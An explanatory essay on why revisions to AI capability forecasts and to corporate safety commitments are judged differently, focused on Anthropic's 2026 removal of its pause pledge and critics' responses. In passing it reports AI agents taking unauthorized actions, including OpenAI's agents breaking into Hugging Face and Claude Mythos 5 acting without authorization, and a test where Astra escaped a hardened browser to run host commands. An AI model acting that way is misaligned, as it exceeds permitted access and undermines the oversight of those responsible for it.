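# Different standards for revising AI capability forecasts and AI safety commitments

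## What forecasts and safety commitments are

AI companies, governments and independent researchers publish capability forecasts, which state what they believe AI will be able to do and when. Companies and governments also make safety commitments, which state what they will do, or refrain from doing, to keep AI safe. OpenAI made a forecast in December 2025 when it warned that its upcoming models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It had also made a commitment not to release any model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks.

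Speakers revise both forecasts and commitments, and their audiences judge these revisions by a revision norm, a shared expectation about whether changing a published statement is normal or blameworthy. Whether the same norm should apply to both depends on what each is for.

### How a forecast fails and how a commitment fails

A forecast fails when events do not match it. Part of a forecaster's job is to revise the forecast when relevant evidence arrives.

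Probability theory gives a fairly exact account of how a good forecast should move. Let p(t) be the probability that a forecaster gives at time t to some fixed event. If the forecaster has used all the information at hand, the expected value of the next probability equals the present one:

E[p(t+1) | everything known at t] = p(t)

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of how AI agents update their beliefs, makes the same point: if an agent is rational, it cannot tell beforehand whether new evidence will raise or lower its estimate. For example, a forecaster who expects to be more confident next month already has a reason to raise their confidence today.

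How much a forecast moves also matters. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) sets out the result that, on average, movement in rational beliefs must equal the reduction in uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance, and a coming test will move that to 70% or 30% with equal likelihood. The movement, measured as the squared change, is 0.04 either way. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), also falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. If, over many forecasts, a forecaster's probabilities move far more than uncertainty falls, the forecaster is probably reacting to noise. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) gives a way to test the calibration of a sequence of forecasts from the revisions alone, so critics need not wait for the event.

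Even so, repeated revisions in one direction don't prove a fault in the forecasting. AI forecasters often publish a median date, the date by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened. This date tends to move later as time passes without the event. If a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely at any moment in the next ten years, the median is five years away. If two years then pass without the event or any other news, the remaining possibilities run from year two to year ten, and the median moves to year six even though the forecaster made no mistake.

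A commitment fails when the person or company that made it does not do what they said. It is useful only if it holds when keeping it becomes inconvenient, because a promise to do what one would have done anyway protects nobody. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies should behave as if they had written their commitments several years ago, and should carry out whatever they would have promised then. One of its examples is an imagined rule from 2020 to pause development if AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour. This approach is appealing because a company with no product at stake would have set the threshold honestly. However, nobody can establish what a company would have written in 2020, and people then knew much less about which behaviours were dangerous.

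### Frontier safety policies and if-then commitments

Most of the company commitments discussed here appear in frontier safety policies, which describe how companies will manage severe risks from their most capable models. The evaluation nonprofit METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Sixteen companies agreed to produce one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. Eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve include provisions for updating the policy.

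Many of these policies are based on if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the idea with an example. If an AI model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must make sure consumers cannot easily get that help from it. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays the model until they are.

To carry out this commitment, a company must first find out what the model can do. The ideal experiment would give people without expertise some money, time, basic equipment and the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so companies use substitutes, from laboratory tasks with harmless materials down to written questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on the written questions is unlikely to guide a novice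 well, but one that does well may or may not be able to, so a careful company leaves a buffer and acts when tests suggest that the threshold is near.

In the Carnegie example, the "then" part has two requirements. The company may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot do this should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

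A company can also include an escape clause that lets it relax the commitment under stated conditions. The Carnegie Endowment suggests wording that would release a company if a rival that has not made the commitments were close to building more capable models. A company that invokes such a clause is acting within its published terms, although readers who never noticed the clause may think it has broken its commitment.

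Some parts of a safety policy are more binding than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The company dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), also provides for a roadmap of safety goals that are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic will publicly grade its progress on them. Missing one of those goals is a lesser failure than breaking a promise. Other policies leave it unclear how binding they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies and found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pauses. Such wording does not commit a company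 to anything if no conduct could count as a breach.

### Why a threshold mixes the two

A company's answer to whether a model can coach a novice through building a weapon is a factual claim and, like a forecast, is wrong if it doesn't match reality. The company's next steps are judged by whether they keep the commitments it made.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 illustrates the two parts. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out this level of ability, and OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. In one of the tests that followed, Astra built a chain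 of attacks that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI's belief changed within a month, while the definition of the threshold stayed the same. If the evidence had instead shown that Astra did not meet the threshold, OpenAI could have lifted the additional controls without breaking any promise.

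Few cases are so clear. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Other developers had the same difficulty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies in 2025 could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold.

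The company that must pay for the safeguards usually also decides whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic's current policy treats its threshold for automated research as met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify that a threshold has been crossed. A company could therefore reduce its own obligations through what looks like an ordinary change of mind about the facts.

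Companies also choose where to set their thresholds. Anterola and colleagues compare OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold, which depends on what a model can do, with Google DeepMind's, which depends on how much additional harm to expect, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. A company revises a belief when it changes its view of a model, but it amends its commitment when it moves the threshold or changes what must happen once a model crosses it, even if the company gives new evidence as the reason.

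### How people receive revisions

Audiences can treat a revised forecast or a revised commitment as either routine or blameworthy, and all four combinations have occurred in AI. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented OpenAI's August judgement as the latest sign of fast-advancing capabilities and did not suggest that OpenAI had misjudged its earlier models. When *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, moved its dates later, some commentators held the change against it.

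Reactions to amended commitments vary as well. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) presented a coming overhaul of OpenAI's policy mainly as a response to a break-in by OpenAI's own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) was less favorable toward an earlier amendment, and its headline emphasized that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

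| | Revision treated as routine | Revision treated as blameworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability forecast or judgement** | OpenAI cannot rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra, after rating earlier models "High" | The authors of AI 2027 move their dates later, and some commentators count it against them |
| **Safety commitment** | OpenAI rewrites its safety policy after its agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI stops treating mass manipulation as a critical risk |

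The table cannot show whether a double standard exists, because the examples differ in too many ways. OpenAI's 2026 rewrite came with new monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs, while its 2025 amendment removed a risk from the list. Even a single amendment can belong in both columns. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic lost some people's trust over its February 2026 revision, but they also think it is good that the company keeps revising its policy.

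### What a fair comparison requires

A double standard would show itself if people reacted differently to revisions that were alike in size, direction, notice given and reliance by others.

The sizes of revisions to forecasts and commitments are hard to compare, because forecasts change by months or percentage points while commitments gain or lose clauses. A workable measure is how much someone who planned around the old statement must change their plan.

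Readers can assess the direction of a revision by asking whom it suits. A later forecast date for dangerous capabilities may suit a company that wants lighter regulation, and an earlier date may suit one that is raising money. But a looser safety commitment nearly always suits the company that made it.

A forecaster who publishes a probability has already told readers to expect it to change. Companies give vaguer warnings about their safety policies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's policy as a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its own. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Readers therefore know that the text may change, but not which promises will be dropped or when. Stelling and colleagues observe that, without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate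 adaptation from weakening.

Whoever invites others to rely on a statement takes on more responsibility for it. Anthropic hoped its policy would lead competitors to adopt similar ones, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. People also rely on forecasts. A ministry, for example, may use one to set its budget. The forecaster owes the ministry honesty and care, but a company that makes a promise must also do what it promised.

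The cleanest test would compare a forecast and a commitment from the same company for the same date. Suppose a company forecasts that its models will do a certain job by March and promises a certain safeguard by March, then moves both to September with the same warning and explanation. If readers accept the new forecast but condemn the delay to the safeguard, the reason is probably that one was a forecast and the other a commitment.

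Real cases seldom match so well, and they differ in one systematic way. Sound forecasts move in both directions, whereas *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced changes to existing commitments in company policies and found that 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Readers who seem to object to amended commitments may therefore object only to loosened ones. Their reactions to tightened commitments, and to forecast revisions that suit the forecaster, would help to distinguish the two objections. A reader who can predict that the next amendment will loosen a policy should also trust that policy somewhat less than its wording alone would warrant, from the day it is published.

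It can be fair to judge a company more harshly for loosening a promise than a forecaster for revising a forecast. A forecaster who responds to new evidence is doing what the audience wanted, while a company that loosens a promise just as it becomes hard to keep removes the protection the promise was meant to provide. But readers would be biased if they condemned a company for dropping a safeguard that new tests had shown to be useless, yet forgave a forecaster who had claimed more certainty than the evidence supported. They would show the opposite bias if they excused every loosened promise as learning and mocked an honest change of forecast.

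Safety commitments are especially hard to judge because they depend on beliefs that ought to change. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping", and warned that many of the tests and safeguards of the time could look ill-conceived within a year or two. A company that takes this seriously will have to amend its policy, and some amendments will loosen it. One check on a looser amendment is whether the company had its reason for the change before the commitment became hard to keep.

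## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its removal

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, the most disputed amendment to a frontier safety policy. Until then, the company had promised not to train or release dangerous models before its safeguards were ready. It now promises to delay only under conditions that depend on its competitors.

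### The pledge and its exceptions, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling (the training of ever more capable models) or delay deployment whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models' capabilities. Version 2.2 (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The pledge covered training as well as deployment because a model can do damage before it is released, for example if someone steals its weights.

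Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about what stronger models could do. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. These include classifiers, which are programs that check what users type and what the model answers and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. At the higher levels, Anthropic had promised to wait for safeguards it had not yet specified.

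The first major revision, version 2.0 in October 2024, made many of the policy's requirements less specific, but Anthropic wrote that it was keeping its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had also reviewed its first year under the policy and found some small lapses, including a round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. The new version extended that interval to six months. Versions 2.1 and 2.2, in 2025, adjusted capability thresholds and a security standard. Version 2.1 also ended a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company had built models at the current one, because, Anthropic said, dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct levels.

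Every version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reserved the company's right to amend it. Under version 3.0 (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes, and the board of directors approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, but does not need its consent. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect but need not give advance notice.

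Version 2 also had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 under its general right to amend it, not under this footnote.

### The parts of version 3.0

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic commits to doing on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A table lists four capability thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the second if it can help expert teams make new ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers systems that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work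 of large research teams.

For each threshold, one column lists Anthropic's own plans and another lists its recommendations for the industry. The two differ most at the fourth threshold, where Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use the model, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results with outside review. It wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

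Anthropic's own plans include some firm promises. At the first threshold, it will keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards, whatever its rivals do. It expects these protections to meet the industry recommendation too, but does not guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting. If the protections proved too weak, the table would not require Anthropic to withdraw the model or stop training its successor.

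The second part is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is for Anthropic to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. The goals are non-binding, but Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. The company hopes that public goals, like the old requirements, will push its teams to do safety work that competes with commercial priorities.

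Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. It must describe the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose missed Roadmap goals and notable departures from the safeguards the previous report described.

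The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports and decide whether development or deployment should go ahead. But both the board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add relatively little to the dangers that other developers' models already create. If the risk across the industry is high, Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. Unacceptable risk was a reason to stop under the old pledge, but version 3.0 allows Anthropic to continue if it discloses the risk and defends its decision.

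The fourth part is external review, which Anthropic must obtain when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic determines that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It receives a nearly complete copy of the report and publishes its assessment, which can criticise a decision to proceed but cannot block it. When Anthropic released version 3.0, none of its models required external review, although the company was already running trial reviews.

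The last part, an appendix on competitors, contains what is left of the duty to delay.

### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

Anthropic had committed to hold back training and deployment until its safeguards reduced the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. It removed that commitment but kept a duty to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models.

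In the first situation, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make such an argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can. The appendix also covers the case where a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but not necessarily to delay.

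The following table compares Anthropic's obligations when it has a highly capable model without adequate safeguards.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Must not train or deploy | Must delay while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all with such models have contained the risk | Must not train or deploy | Must delay until it at least matches their protection |
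| One has passed the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No duty to delay |
| The evidence is unclear | Must not train or deploy | No duty to delay, unless Anthropic judges that one of the first two situations applies |

The last row shows the largest change. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model, cannot yet show that it is safe, and does not know how far behind its rivals are. Under version 2, the pledge would have applied, because Anthropic could not point to a rival that had passed the threshold without safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could usually proceed, because it would lack the clear evidence of a lead that would oblige it to delay.

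Such uncertainty is likely to be common. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, and will have to use its best judgement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was about to build a comparable model. The conditions for the second situation are also hard to meet, since a single careless competitor at the frontier would rule it out.

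Both duties to delay apply only to highly capable models. A model could help novices make biological weapons without being able to double the speed of AI progress. Anthropic would then have to maintain its ASL-3 protections but would have no duty to delay.

Anthropic was open about the change, explaining in the introduction to version 3.0 that it was moving away from unilateral commitments and publishing a longer explanation the same day. The policy's changelog entry is much less informative, describing version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and referring readers to the separate explanation. In May 2026, Anthropic listed redlines (marked-up copies showing every textual difference) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0.

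### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that the danger to the world depends on all developers, so a company that reduces only its own risk may achieve little. If it pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the paused company loses some of its ability to do safety research and influence others. A pause by one careful developer could therefore leave the world less safe.

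Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore revised a commitment partly because of a prediction about its competitors.

Anthropic gave three further reasons in its separate explanation. The first was that its capability thresholds were ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments that a danger had arrived. The second was that some later safeguards would be beyond the reach of a single company. Anthropic had expected this, and had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them. The third was that, by 2026, governments had moved slowly and had come to favour competitiveness and economic growth over safety.

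The third reason was that a company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND. According to the report, RAND's highest security standard, which should stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to reach this standard before training a model might have to wait indefinitely.

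Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's intention. It also dropped the lists of controls for future safety levels, which it had found too rigid, and now specifies what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. Such an argument can include safeguards that nobody has invented yet, but outsiders will find it harder to check than a list. Anthropic accepted that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and thought that third parties should ideally decide.

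These reasons apply less to the ASL-3 part of the old pledge, because Anthropic says it had put those safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. Its case for the amendment rests on the higher levels, which it had not yet reached.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Some readers of version 3.0 were unsure whether Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it to. Version 3.1, which took effect on April 2, 2026, clarified that it could. Anthropic wrote that "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" development in any circumstances it considers appropriate, and that this had already been true under version 3.0. The clarification did not create a new duty.

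Version 3.1 also clarified that a model counts as having doubled the rate of AI progress only if the total improvement in AI capabilities doubles, not just researchers' productivity. This affects the duty to delay, which depends on a similar test. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The estimate does not show whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold, because METR used a different baseline and did not credit AI with the whole increase.

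Version 3.2, on April 29, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This strengthened oversight of decisions to proceed but did not give the Trust the power to order a pause. Version 3.3, on May 26, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and changed how Anthropic reports on individual models between Risk Reports. Anthropic does not mention restoring the old pledge in its notes on these three versions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps the appendix on competitors.

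### Voluntary pauses in 2026

Anthropic has held back models since it first published the policy, both before and after removing the pledge. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months.

Anthropic also paused some training in the summer of 2026. In mid-August, it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents that had come to light in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions.

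Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies across the industry must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. He announced further steps by Anthropic in a second essay on November 30.

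### The pause of November 2026

The clearest of these steps is Anthropic's decision to postpone the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights better. He described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident.

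Reports of the announcement differ on whether Anthropic also paused releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists paused model launches among Anthropic's voluntary safety practices, but gives the six-week period only for pretraining. The two measures are separate, since a company can delay training one model while it releases another. During a pause in general release, Anthropic could also still give selected partners early access, as it had earlier in the year.

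Anthropic is continuing to develop AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. On the last point, Amodei writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is broad, but it depends on the company's general view of AI, whereas the 2023 pledge depended on the safeguards for a particular model.

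*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

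He also wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as ABC News reported. This resembles the rule Anthropic set for itself in 2023, but would bind every developer. The proposal is consistent with the company's reason for removing the pledge, which was that such a rule works poorly when only one company follows it.

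Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slows Anthropic down. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the time on later stages of their training. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were fake.

Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic itself therefore decides when pretraining can begin, just as it decides under version 3.0 whether its circumstances require a delay.

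## The view that weakening a pledge breaks a promise

Many people who follow AI safety closely think Anthropic broke a promise when it removed its pledge to pause, even though it followed its own procedure for amending the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this case at length in his April 2026 essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he also collects other critics' arguments and replies from Anthropic staff. Most of these critics object to how Anthropic treated the people who believed the old policy, and don't claim that the policy was a good one.

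### The argument from reliance

The argument starts from Anthropic's choice of words. In 2023 the company wrote that it committed to pause, telling readers they could count on it, when it could have just described its current practice or its plans. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, told Anthropic employee Drake Thomas, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, that the purpose of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable.

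The critics argue that people relied on the pledge. Mowshowitz describes the policy as a de facto compromise in which many people who feared advanced AI accepted that Anthropic would keep building it, because the company had said it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. In Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, Anthropic and its staff used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary if-then commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that the pledge also helped Anthropic raise money from investors who cared about safety.

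A commitment is not binding if whoever made it can drop it at will. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described the new policy as an attempt to work out which firm commitments have the most leverage. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that a company cannot learn this by making "firm commitments" and then replacing them, because commitments it can replace this way were never firm.

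Companies must therefore face a penalty for dropping a voluntary pledge, and Mowshowitz thinks public anger was meant to be that penalty. If keeping a pledge would cost a company $1 billion in lost business, and breaking it would cost $2 billion in lost recruits, customers and goodwill, the company will keep it. But if the public forgives every breach that has a good reason behind it, the company can avoid the $2 billion loss by finding such a reason, and it will look hard for one to avoid losing $1 billion. The critics conclude that companies must be penalized for dropping a pledge even when dropping it is right.

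### The evidence of reliance

Habryka gives the most detailed account of what Anthropic employees said. He reports that on more than a dozen occasions they compared the policy to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He had sought out many of these conversations because he believed Anthropic had broken an earlier assurance not to advance the state of the art in AI. Some employees also told him that the company aimed to withstand hacking by state-backed groups and was ready to pause if it could not. That level of security is close to the standard that Anthropic later said no company could reach alone.

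His account is one critic's memory of private conversations, but some of the evidence is in writing. In 2023 someone complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, or for how long. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause, and said the person had evidently not read the policy. After the February change, Habryka presented this reply as typical of how Anthropic staff had treated doubters.

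Hubinger answered that he had said only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. He added that people should now put less weight on the theory behind such policies, which had depended on governments turning them into regulation. His explanation fits part of the exchange, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and conditions the company can rewrite do not settle that. Thomas thought critics had taken the comment out of context, although he expected that Anthropic staff had sometimes used the policy to dismiss critics.

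According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%. A senior employee's confident forecast that the pledge would bind the company gave people deciding whether to trust Anthropic a reason to rely on the pledge, even if Hubinger was sincere but wrong.

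Thomas provides the best evidence, because it counts against his own employer. He wrote that much of the policy's first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those who had acted badly. He said the policy had definitely played some part in recruitment, though the earlier talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disagreed that the pledge had held back regulation. He saw its purpose as making if-then rules easier to write into law by showing that they worked inside companies. He declined to comment on fundraising.

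### Blame for a correct decision

Mowshowitz holds that a good defence of Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge "does not excuse you from its consequences". He does thank the company for announcing the change before it had to break the pledge in practice, which he considers more honest than breaking it silently later. He also stresses that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to make a senseless pause just because it once said it would.

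Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic is trying to do, and thought the company should never have published it. He therefore thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants to hold the people who made the promise accountable. On this view, much of the fault lies in Anthropic's 2023 decision to make a promise it was unlikely to keep. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but he thinks the old policy would be an odd reason to do so.

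People who hold this view also have an answer to the defence that circumstances changed. Bowman wrote that Anthropic had "misjudged what the environment would look like" for policy and coordination. Few people would blame Anthropic for revising its forecast of how governments and rivals would behave if it had only published a forecast, but it had also made a promise that turned out to depend on that forecast. Mowshowitz argues that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so from the start.

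Anthropic had partly said so in version 2's footnote about less careful rivals. The footnote applied if a rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world and Anthropic would add little to it. Anthropic wrote that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate. A careful reader would have expected an exception for emergencies, but would have had little reason to expect Anthropic to drop the rule before one arrived.

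The critics say less about how large the penalty for weakening a pledge should be. Mowshowitz writes that it depends on the circumstances, and the penalty he applies is a loss of credibility. When Thomas described Anthropic as "committed" to a reporting practice in the new policy, Habryka objected to the word, and Thomas offered "committed to under this policy" instead. Mowshowitz rejected that too and proposed "intending". Readers similarly give less weight to the next forecast from a forecaster with a poor record.

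One reader of the essay worried that the critics were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought laughed at the idea of safety. If a company is punished only for breaking promises, its safest course is to promise nothing. Defenders of the reliance argument can answer that a pledge brings recruits and goodwill that a company without one never receives, but this holds only if people trust a company without a pledge less.

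### Yudkowsky's different complaint

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, is just as critical of Anthropic but does not claim to feel betrayed by the change to its policy. He wrote that he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever given the policy the slightest credence. He asked other people to update their beliefs and stop being surprised in the same direction every time.

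Yudkowsky judges Anthropic's pledge mainly as evidence about what the company will do. As far as he could recall, AI companies that promised to later do something safe and expensive had always broken the promise when the time came to keep it. His one exception was Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who turned down higher offers to sell the company to Google with an ethics board. Anyone who holds this view should expect the next pledge to fail too, and should revise their expectations little when it does.

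Readers reacted in ways that fit each position. One wrote to Mowshowitz that they had stopped taking any of Anthropic's corporate statements at face value. Another commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, was not angry about the weakening, which was already "priced in", and was glad that Anthropic had stated it openly.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises, and also that people who predicted this deserve credit for their forecasts. These views are in some tension, since the easier it was to foresee the change, the less reasonable it was to rely on the pledge. Mowshowitz replies that an inevitable betrayal is worse than a surprising one, because it means people should expect more betrayals.

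Credit for a forecast also requires a record of it. One commenter searched for a written prediction by Yudkowsky that the policy was empty and found none. Another recalled hearing him make several such predictions to Anthropic staff and others at an event in 2024. Mikhail Samin has a clearer claim to credit because he published a long criticism of Anthropic in November 2025. According to a summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, he argued that the company had quietly weakened its policy over time.

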